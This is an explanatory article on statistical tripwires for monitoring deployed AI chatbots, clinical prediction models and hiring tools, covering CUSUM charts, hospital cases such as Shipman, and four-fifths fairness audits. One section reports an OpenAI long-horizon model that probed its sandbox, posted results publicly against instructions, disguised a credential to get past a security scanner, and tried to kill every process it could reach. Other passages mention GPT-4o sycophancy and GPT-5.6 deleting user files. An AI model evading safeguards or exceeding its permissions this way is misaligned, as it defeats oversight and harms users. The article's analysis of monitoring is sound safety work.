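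On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between Claude's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on April 20. If the drop was three percentage points on a test of 500 tasks, of which the model normally solves 70%, it was only about one standard deviation of the difference between two separate runs. Each run would need about 4,200 tasks for the drop to reach three standard deviations, although comparing both prompts on the same tasks would usually reduce that number. With many evaluations, one could also show a drop by chance. But removing a line from a prompt takes little effort, so Anthropic had good reason to act on weak evidence.

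### Long-running models

The tests in these cases mostly missed faults in a product that people were already using. OpenAI found a different gap in early 2026 or shortly after, when its staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes behavior that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured.

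In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat channel. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to isolate it, and then posted the results on a public website as well. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Controls that judged each action separately could miss this kind of behavior because each step might look acceptable.

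The length of a test matters even if a model's behavior never changes. If a model has a 0.1% chance of getting around a restriction in any hour of work, a one-hour test will almost always find no incident, while a 100-hour run has nearly a 10% chance of one. A better tripwire would use tasks as long as the real ones and count every attempt to get around a block, including failed ones. Since earlier models usually stopped at a barrier, a single attempt could be enough to trigger it.

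OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume the work after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low in severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command failed only because it timed out, so it would not have triggered a tripwire that counted only actual damage.

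OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It did not publish the number of sessions or false alarms, so the result is hard to interpret. Even 1,000 sessions without an incident would be consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000. Evaluations built from known incidents are also weak tests of new kinds of failure, especially if the developer trains the model to pass them. Keeping some incidents out of training would give a fairer result.

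### How the failures compare

The table gives the time from each change to its first fix or reversal.

| Change | Time in use | What revealed it | Why the checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | Usage data and user feedback | No metric for sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled its testers |
| Claude routing fault | 30 days | User complaints | The metrics were noisy and combined all servers |
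| Codex library fault | About 100 days | An outside developer | Average response times hid a small group |
| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | A few hours | Users' posts | The edit bypassed review |
| Grok code update, July 2025 | 16 hours | Bad public answers | Old instructions entered through other code |
| Claude Code memory bug | 15 days | User complaints | It affected only resumed sessions and was hard to reproduce |
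| Claude Code length limit | 4 days | User complaints and broader tests | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |

Stricter limits on the existing metrics would have done little in most of these cases. GPT-4o's approval ratings had improved, and a tighter limit on a combined average would mostly have produced more false alarms. The companies needed a new metric for sycophancy, separate charts for servers and session types, and a direct check on the instructions reaching Grok.

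Published cases leave out the changes that nobody noticed, and probably most of those that a tripwire caught before anyone complained, because vendors have little reason to report them. User complaints may be prominent in the table partly because they force companies to explain themselves. Even for known faults, vendors often publish only a short notice. In May 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed two problems that had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for about 48 hours, but no formal postmortem followed, according to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026). When GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files that July, a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) described the circumstances in which this usually happened and mentioned "a handful of reports", but gave no rate.

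The tripwires suggested here also look better in hindsight, because it is easy to choose a metric once the fault is known. Nobody has measured how many false alarms they would have given in the months before the incidents. A vendor could find out by running them on old data. It could also estimate how many faults it misses by introducing some deliberately. For example, it could misroute 1% of its test traffic on a date the monitoring team does not know, and record whether and how quickly an alarm goes off.

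## Evidence from hospitals that monitor prediction models

Researchers can test tripwires against real outcomes in medicine because hospitals usually find out whether a patient survived. Chatbot vendors rarely learn whether an answer helped or harmed the person who received it. Medical baselines also shift, because patients, treatments and equipment change. Hospitals were using control charts to monitor surgeons before they had many prediction models.

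### Adjusting for each patient's risk

A surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths, and an ordinary CUSUM cannot separate this effect from bad surgery. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved the problem by scoring each operation according to the patient's risk before surgery. Their data covered 6,994 heart operations at one British center from 1992 to 1998, and about 6.6% of the patients died within 30 days. They used the first two years of data to derive a formula that converts factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function into a probability of death, p, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

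Their chart tests whether the odds of death have doubled. Each operation adds

log(2 / (1 + p)) if the patient dies, or log(1 / (1 + p)) if the patient survives,

and the total returns to zero whenever it turns negative, as in Page's CUSUM. If a patient with a 2.5% risk dies, the total rises by 0.67, and if that patient survives, it falls by 0.024. For a patient with a 54% risk, a death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

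The adjustment changed the conclusions about the trainee surgeons and one experienced surgeon. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, and by March 1995 an unadjusted chart had signaled that the trainees were better than their colleagues. The adjusted chart showed that they were doing about as well as expected with such easy cases. An unadjusted chart also raised an alarm about the experienced surgeon in late 1994, but the adjusted chart did not.

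With the limit at 4.5, the center would have a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years. It would need 215 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds. A simpler chart, which adds up actual deaths minus expected deaths, would need 485 patients at the same false-alarm rate.

Risk adjustment is reliable only if the risk score is. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who overstate the difficulty of their cases, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than predicted. The study's score therefore leaves out the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, even though that difficulty affects the risk. The trainees' results were also flawed, because when an operation went badly, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's.

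### Bristol and Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a similar method, based on Wald's test, to two British scandals to find out when it would have raised an alarm. For heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995, the alarm would have come after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register. For Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and was arrested in 1998, it would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. The method raised no alarm about a team of heart surgeons in London.

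The choice of baseline changed the date of the Shipman alarm by 12 years. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) add in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that the 1985 date is only theoretical, because nobody had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients.

The public inquiry into Shipman's crimes commissioned a trial of CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that a chart designed to detect very high death rates raised an alarm for Shipman and 11 others. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) describes a more sensitive version that flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. It had an estimated 97% chance of detecting a doctor with the specified excess of deaths and a 5% false-alarm rate.

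An investigation of the 11 other doctors found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. The researchers had adjusted for age but knew little else about the patients' health. If the same proportions held for all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the stricter chart would flag about 320 of them and the more sensitive one about 880. According to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British public inquiry, the alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman, but it could not by itself have shown that he was a murderer.

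*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compares alarms from a sequential test with official judgments in Massachusetts, using data on 23,020 heart bypass operations over 83 hospital-years. The test flagged six hospital-years at three hospitals, while the state had identified five at two hospitals in its reports.

### From an alarm to an investigation

In 2007, England's health regulator began following up such alarms nationally. It could run around 200,000 CUSUMs at a time, covering about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital organizations, or trusts. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues explain how they chose the limit in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2012). They wanted fewer than 10% of alarms to be false, and a procedure that recalculated the limit from the data usually set it so that a normal series had about a 0.001 probability of exceeding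 it. Because a moving limit was hard to justify to the public, they fixed this probability at 0.001.

The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first checked for recording errors and unusual patients, and of 85 alerts in the year to July 2008, they raised 42 with the hospitals. One trust, Mid Staffordshire, had been triggering alerts since mid-2007. It repeatedly blamed coding errors in its records, and the regulator did not open an investigation until March 2008. Investigators then found sustained excess deaths and many organizational failures. The limit had correctly flagged a problem, but the regulator had relied too long on the trust's own explanations.

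Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, studied 172 alerts from a parallel system at Imperial College London. The system's alert threshold gave each series, meaning one patient group at one trust, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. With 122 patient groups at 135 trusts, that still meant up to 17 false alarms a year, and chance could explain 19% of all the alerts in the study period.

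Deaths relative to the expected number fell by 61% within nine months of an alert, but most of the fall came too early for the alert to have caused it. In the affected patient groups, monthly deaths averaged 3.8 in the quarter before the alert and 2.5 in the quarter after it, yet the letter notifying the hospital took about three months to arrive. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves, and regression to the mean is another likely reason. An alert tends to go off when chance has pushed a count up, so the next count will usually be lower even if nobody acts. Likewise, if the chatbot company rolled back its model after a false alarm, violations would return to normal anyway, and the rollback would seem to have worked.

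### Prediction models with known outcomes

Amsterdam's university hospital ran an early test of control charts on a deployed model between October 2021 and September 2022. The model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive, so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) charted three monthly measures of the model's accuracy over 3,035 emergency visits. They calculated the control limits from the average and variation of those same months. The AUC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. No accuracy measure crossed its limits, and the researchers saw no need to recalibrate the model. The share of patients admitted to the hospital fell below its lower limit, probably because of changes in COVID-19 practice.

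This is only weak evidence that the model was stable. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so chance alone would give the monthly AUC a standard deviation of about 0.05. A lower limit three standard deviations below the mean would be near 0.63, so a drop from 0.78 to 0.70 would usually raise no alarm. The limits were also calculated from the same year they were used to test, so the charts could not reveal a fault that was present all year.

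The US Veterans Health Administration, which has over five million patients a year, uses an algorithm to estimate each veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) compared the algorithm's accuracy between 2016 and 2021, counting the highest-scoring tenth of veterans as high-risk. The study was retrospective and set no alarm limit. Precision, the share of high-risk veterans who were hospitalized or died, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the researchers estimated that false positives rose by 18,288. Most of the change coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. Retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

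Precision declined because hospitalizations and deaths became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. If they had stayed as common as before, precision would still have been about 18%. The algorithm had not become worse at identifying who was at risk, since in both the first and the last year its high-risk group included about 48% of the veterans who went on to be hospitalized or die. An alarm on precision would have been useful to clinics with more false positives to handle, but retraining the algorithm would have been the wrong response.

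There are more than 500,000 high-risk veterans each year, so a difference in precision of 0.2 percentage points between two years would exceed three standard deviations. A chart with conventional limits would flag changes too small to matter, so the agency would need to set a tolerance. The Amsterdam hospital would not benefit from a tolerance until it had more data.

### Late outcomes

The veterans' algorithm makes 90-day predictions, so nobody can fully score each one until three months later. In heart surgery the wait is 30 days. Surgeons doing about 1,000 operations a year would need 11 weeks to treat the 215 patients that Steiner and colleagues' chart requires, and they would operate on about 80 more before the last of those outcomes was known.

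Delay can also bias a chart. A hospital learns of a death immediately but has to wait the full 30 days to count a survivor. If it updated the chart as news arrived, the first month would contain only deaths. It can avoid this by adding every patient to the chart 30 days after their operation, but then an early death may not appear for up to a month.

Feng and colleagues point out that hospitals can chart a model's inputs without waiting for outcomes. In Amsterdam, however, admissions moved outside their limits while the accuracy measures stayed within theirs. An input alarm is therefore a better reason to collect outcomes sooner than to withdraw the model.

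### Treatment that changes the outcome

A useful warning leads doctors to act, and their action can prevent the event the model predicted. Feng and colleagues list this among the main difficulties in monitoring clinical AI. Suppose a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure, and 40 of every 100 patients it flags would have an episode without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent three-quarters of the episodes, only 10 patients have one. The model's apparent precision is then 10% instead of 40%, and a tripwire on precision would go off because doctors had acted on the warnings and prevented the other 30 episodes.

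The effect can also hide a real decline. Suppose the model deteriorates until only 25 of every 100 flagged patients are at risk, and doctors lose confidence and stop responding. All 25 then have an episode, so apparent precision rises from 10% to 25%, although the model is worse and more patients come to harm.

Schinkel and colleagues avoided this problem because doctors could not see their model's predictions. But if doctors start using the model and stop ordering blood cultures for patients it rates as low-risk, the hospital will no longer know how many of those patients had bacteria in their blood. It could keep testing a random 5% of them. The equivalent for the blood-pressure model would be to withhold a random 5% of warnings, which would be hard to justify to the patients concerned.

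### Monitoring without outcomes

Hospitals can detect some faults without outcome data. Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic use 17 algorithms developed in-house, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes daily automatic emails that warn technical staff of failures, and weekly control charts of how often each algorithm runs. The limits on these charts come from data from before the current year. Other alerts flag a new scanner model or a value outside the range seen before.

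A weekly count fell to zero in two cases. In the first, someone had changed the description attached to certain brain scans, so the software stopped sending them to the algorithm that maps nerve fibers. Staff ran the algorithm on request while they corrected the routing rules. In the second, an infrastructure change had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate, and the clinic retired it because another model could do the job. On a third chart, the count was unexpectedly high because a new user was working with the wrong algorithm's results, and the team improved its training materials.

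The nerve-fiber algorithm normally runs 29 times a week, so a week with no runs is very unlikely to be due to chance. Another of the clinic's algorithms averages three runs a week. If its runs are independent, it will have none in about one week in 20, so a tripwire set at zero should fire only after two or three weeks in a row without a run.

Tracking what a model reports comes closer to checking whether its results are right than counting how often it is used. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) did this in a British simulation, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on old images at two hospital trusts. In this federated system, each trust processes its own images and shares only summary results. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, the researchers estimated how often the tool should report it given the patient's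 age and sex. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart then tested whether the odds of a report had doubled or halved. They simulated each chart 5,000 times with no change and set a limit that about 5% of the simulations crossed.

Four findings set off an alarm, although neither vendor had updated its tool. About 80 charts with this limit would produce four alarms on average even if nothing had changed, and Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts they ran. Some of the alarms could also reflect a real change in the patients, since adjusting for age and sex is crude. The researchers did not test any corrective action.

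Another part of the system flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. Most had real defects, such as poor positioning, but the number means little because the limit was close to the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, and a limit set that way flags nearly a tenth of any collection. All these results come from one trust because the system deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the other trust's data too late. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

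### Should valid tests be standard?

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. They write that patients may already have been harmed by the time doctors notice a decline in a model's performance. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals may be monitoring some of the other 91% on their own.

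In the procedure Dolin and colleagues propose, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed since before deployment. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen on clinical grounds. A separate test checks whether performance has fallen below an absolute minimum. The hospital then looks for the groups of patients most affected, which also matters for fairness. Dolin and colleagues prefer this to having the model continually retrain itself, which requires a steady supply of correct outcomes and leaves auditors without a fixed version to examine.

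The practical objections are considerable. Correct outcomes are scarce, and judging by the Amsterdam figures, a single hospital may need many months of them to detect a moderate decline. Dolin and colleagues suggest faster substitutes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90 days, though they acknowledge these add noise and may become less reliable over time. Their tests also assume cases within each period are independent. A hospital that repeats the tests every month would need sequential versions, and too many alarms would wear out its staff.

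The two-stage design can miss a silent update, which changes the model but not the patients' data. The first test would find no change in the data, so the hospital might never run the second. A hospital that rents its model should therefore test performance on a schedule, whether or not the data have changed.

### What carries over to chatbots

Dolin and colleagues leave out language models because they consider monitoring still unsolved even for simpler predictive tools. But risk adjustment should work for a chatbot if the company can estimate the chance of a violation from facts known before the chatbot answers. In the earlier example, conversations with testers break a rule six times as often as those with ordinary customers, and the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.5% when the testers' share doubles. An unadjusted CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds would then climb by about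 0.45 a day and reach a limit of 4.5 in about ten days. With Steiner and colleagues' risk-adjusted scores, the daily sum would average −4.4, and the CUSUM would stay near zero.

The adjustment works differently here because violations are rare. A violation adds almost the same amount for either group (0.69 for a customer and 0.66 for a tester), but a clean conversation subtracts six times as much for a tester as for a customer. The company therefore has to record the group for every conversation it grades, including the clean ones.

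Finding a true outcome is much harder. A coding assistant's program passes or fails its tests, and a retailer can check whether a customer had to ask about the same refund again within a week. A company can chart these results much as a hospital charts deaths, with similar delays. Most answers from a general-purpose chatbot produce no comparable result, so the company has to rely on a grader's opinion of the text.

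Even where outcome data exist, the company's safeguards can distort them. If the chatbot passes angry customers to human staff who resolve their problems, the number of complaints will understate the chatbot's faults, just as the trainees' figures left out the operations that senior surgeons had taken over. If a filter blocks an answer, nobody learns what the user would have done with it. The company can still measure the chatbot apart from its safeguards by grading the drafts that the filter blocked and the conversations that the chatbot handed to staff.

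Users' reactions are an ambiguous substitute for outcomes. In the British simulation, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the X-ray tools' results over ten sessions. The odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session at one trust but did not rise at the other. No reader's chart crossed its limits. Without the true diagnoses, Luis and colleagues could not tell whether readers had learned when to trust the tools or had stopped checking them. Users' approval of a chatbot can also rise for reasons other than better answers, as it did when GPT-4o became more flattering.

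## Thresholds for bias metrics

A chatbot can treat one group of people worse than another while its overall violation rate stays at 1%. To detect this, a tripwire has to compare rates between groups. The best-known limit for such a comparison comes from American employment law.

### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could violate Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, without intending to discriminate. The company had required a high-school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted joint guidelines that set a numeric threshold for this kind of discrimination, known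 as *disparate impact*.

The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 10% of male applicants and 7.5% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the limit.

Under the same paragraph of the regulations, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers or if a recruiting program has attracted an unusual pool of applicants. The recruiting exception deals with a traffic shift. If a campaign doubles the number of women who apply but few of the additional applicants are qualified, women's selection rate falls by almost half, even though the employer judges each applicant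 as before.

The agencies also usually look at the whole hiring process before its parts. Suppose an AI tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women to an interview, and the interviewers then hire 20% of those men and 30% of those women. The final rates are 10% and 10.5%, so the process meets the rule even though the tool's own ratio is 0.7. To detect a change in the tool, an employer therefore needs a separate tripwire on it.

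The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law may apply to AI selection tools, but federal support for the rule has since collapsed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that such results should matter only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

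The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis, another law firm. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review notes that this would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep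 testing for adverse impact.

The law also restricts what an employer can do after an alarm. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed others. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated, since it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes. A safer response is to check whether the tool measures something the job requires, and whether an equally good tool would produce a smaller gap.

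### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and publish a summary. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) explains the main metric, the *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

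The law sets no limit on this ratio and requires no response to a low one, so it creates a metric and a checking schedule but not a tripwire. Audits are also only yearly, so if a vendor altered its tool the day after one, the employer could use the altered version for almost a year before the next audit.

For tools that produce scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can understate the gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and their scores follow bell curves, with the women's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women then score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, it interviews 12.2% of men and 7.8% of women, a ratio of 0.64.

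Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits and found 116, in 44 reports that covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. They cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. These figures may make the tools in use look less biased than they are, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software, and some may not publish their audits.

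The state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The bias audits required by the law take their race and sex categories from a federal workforce report that the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing in July, so the city may have to define its own.

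### Size and significance

The four-fifths rule works badly as a tripwire on small samples. Suppose a tool selects men and women at the same true rate of 10%, and each audit covers 500 of each. The expected number selected is 50 per group, with a standard deviation of 6.7. By chance alone, the lower observed rate falls below four-fifths of the higher one in about 24% of audits. An employer that checked a new sample every month would have about three false alarms a year.

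Small samples also make real gaps harder to detect. The table shows both errors. Its second column assumes true rates of 10% and 7%, a ratio of 0.7.

| Applicants per group | False alarms with equal rates | Missed gaps with a true ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 2% |

The error rates depend on the selection rate as well as the sample size. If the tool selected half of all applicants instead of a tenth, samples of 500 per group would give a false alarm in only about one audit in 2,500.

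A significance test controls false alarms but doesn't measure whether a difference is large enough to matter. With 50,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 10% and 9.4% differ by a highly significant 3.2 standard deviations, yet their ratio is 0.94. With 500 per group, the ratio of 7.6% to 10% is 0.76, which is below the limit, but the rates differ by only 1.3 standard deviations.

A tripwire therefore needs both a ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to attribute to chance. At a selection rate of 10% and a 5% significance level, the significance test is the stricter condition for groups of fewer than about 1,400 applicants, and the ratio is stricter for larger groups. The combined rule still misses many gaps in small samples. With 500 applicants per group and true rates of 10% and 7%, it raises an alarm only about 40% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the tool is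 fair.

### Betting on a gap between groups

Repeating a significance test after every hiring round would bring back the false alarms, as it does for any metric. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an e-process. A bettor takes the next man and the next woman to apply, and after each pair the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ(M − W),

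where M and W are 1 if the tool selected that person and 0 otherwise. With a stake λ of 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% if the tool selects only the man, shrinks by 20% if it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same selection rate, the bet is fair, so an alarm at 20 times the starting wealth has the usual 5% lifetime limit on false alarms.

The bet stays fair if both rates move together, so a hiring freeze that cut both from 10% to 2% would not cause a false alarm. Chugg and colleagues also allow an auditor to sample some people more often than others, as long as the auditor knows the sampling probabilities and weights the results to match.

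With true rates of 10% and 7%, the best fixed stake reaches the limit after about 1,000 pairs on average. The published method learns its stake from earlier pairs, so it takes somewhat longer. It will also eventually detect a gap too small to matter. At 10% and 9.4%, the best stake would need about 29,000 pairs, which a large recruiter could easily collect.

The employer can build the four-fifths limit into the bet by changing the factor to

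1 + λ(0.8 × M − W), with λ between 0 and 1.

The bettor can now expect a profit only if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. This version flags a ratio of 0.94 only by chance, but it is much slower. With selection rates of 10% for men and 7% for women, it needs about 7,400 pairs instead of 1,000, because the evidence has to show that the ratio is below 0.8, not just below 1.

A monitor's guarantees depend on what its owner assumes about how the monitored system can change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias may vary. Measuring the share of heads so far requires no assumptions, because the monitor records every toss, but bounding the long-run share does, because a coin that has always landed on tails could start landing on heads tomorrow. If the coin never changes, a monitor can estimate both shares and the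 coin's current bias.

After a silent update, an employer wants to know the tool's current bias. If the bias could change completely before every decision, a single decision would reveal almost nothing about it, so the employer has to assume something about how quickly the tool can change. Cano and colleagues review methods for two such assumptions, that the bias follows a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its present one) or that it moves by additive steps. They also distinguish monitors that are reliable at any single moment from anytime-valid ones, which are reliable at all moments simultaneously.

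### A limit that failed to transfer

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses over a baseline, on gaps in error rates between groups of patients. They used synthetic data for 16 medical prediction tasks, which let them introduce a shift and know exactly when it began. Their metric, the *equalized-odds difference*, is the larger of two gaps between groups: one in the share of sick patients the model correctly flags, and the other in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.

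They made 48 runs at each of three alarm limits.

| Limit | Shifts detected, out of 48 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 41 | 59 |
| Middle | 40 | 27 |
| Highest | 38 | 11 |

The highest limit avoids 48 of the 59 false alarms and misses only three more shifts. But the errors depended far more on the simulated population than on the disease. At the middle limit, none of the 27 false alarms came from the populations that produced seven of the eight missed shifts. A limit high enough to prevent false alarms in one population could therefore miss shifts in another, and Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population does not transfer.

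The results give a hospital good reason to distrust a vendor's default limit, though they don't show how large such gaps are in real hospitals, and the best limit in this simulation may not be the best elsewhere. Instead of relying on the default, a hospital could run the chart on its own past data from a period it considers normal, and repeat this for several periods to see how much the number of false alarms varies.

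### Metrics that conflict

A tool can pass one fairness test and fail another on the same decisions. Suppose 20% of applicants in group A and 10% in group B are qualified. The tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% |
| All applicants selected | 24% | 17% |
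| Selected applicants who are qualified | 67% | 47% |

The equalized-odds difference is zero, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.71, which would set off a four-fifths alarm. If the share of qualified applicants in group B had been 20% the year before, the ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.71 only because the applicants changed. Adjusting the tool to equalize the selection rates would make the error rates unequal.

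Repairs can conflict in the same way. In KAISEN, choosing a separate cutoff for each group reduced the equalized-odds difference in all 48 runs, but making the predicted probabilities more accurate within each group reduced it in only 19.

No statistical method can decide which gap matters most, so the owner has to choose a primary metric in advance, based on the harm each type of error causes. Roy and colleagues do this for a sepsis warning tool. Because a missed case can be fatal within hours, while a false warning mostly wastes tests and attention, they prioritize the share of cases missed in each group at a fixed rate of warnings.

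### Missing data and small groups

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and an audit that leaves them out can be badly wrong. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 1,000 men and 90 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. It also selects 50 of another 500 applicants whose sex is unknown. If half of those 500 are women, but only 10 of the 50 selected are women, the true selection rates are 11.2% for men and 8% for women, and the ratio is 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after accounting for missing data, the tools in New York's audits could often be in violation.

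An auditor can report the range of ratios possible given the missing records. Here, assigning those records in the way least favorable to women gives a ratio of 0.43, so the range is too wide to be conclusive and the employer needs better data. It could ask applicants again after the decision, when they may worry less about how the employer will use the answer. A second tripwire, set on the share of missing records, would show when the ratio had become less reliable, for example because of a new application form.

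Combining seven race categories with two sexes gives 14 groups, and small groups often fall below a four-fifths threshold by chance. A group of 40 applicants with a true selection rate of 10% would average four selections. Even if the comparison group's rate is known to be exactly 10%, the small group's rate will be less than four-fifths of it 42% of the time. Comparing every group with the one that has the highest observed rate makes false alarms more likely, because that rate is usually high partly by luck. With 500 people in each of 14 groups and no real differences, nearly every audit would find at least one violation.

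*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes using a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior expectation, for small ones. For example, if a tool selects two of 40 applicants from a group and the prior counts as much as 100 earlier applicants with a 10% selection rate, the estimate is 12/140, or 8.6%, instead of 5%. This reduces false alarms, but a strong prior can also conceal real bias.

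Ferrara also defines a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for the test to detect a violation, so the audit should report the result as inconclusive. In KAISEN, Roy and colleagues made a similar correction by dividing each gap by the smallest gap the data could reliably detect. This ratio predicted which gaps would be statistically significant much better than their raw size did. The usable sample is even smaller for error rates. For missed cases, it is limited by the number of sick patients in the smaller group, however many healthy patients that group contains.

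The employer can pool several months of data, which the federal rule allows. But it needs about 3,200 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 8%. A group with 40 applicants a month would take almost seven years to reach 3,200.

### Paired prompts for chatbots

A chatbot usually has no selection rate, and its owner rarely knows which groups its users belong to. A tester can avoid both problems by sending the same request twice and changing only one detail, such as the user's name. The tester chooses how many requests to send for each group, so no data are missing and no group is too small. As with any probe set, changes in who uses the chatbot cannot affect the result.

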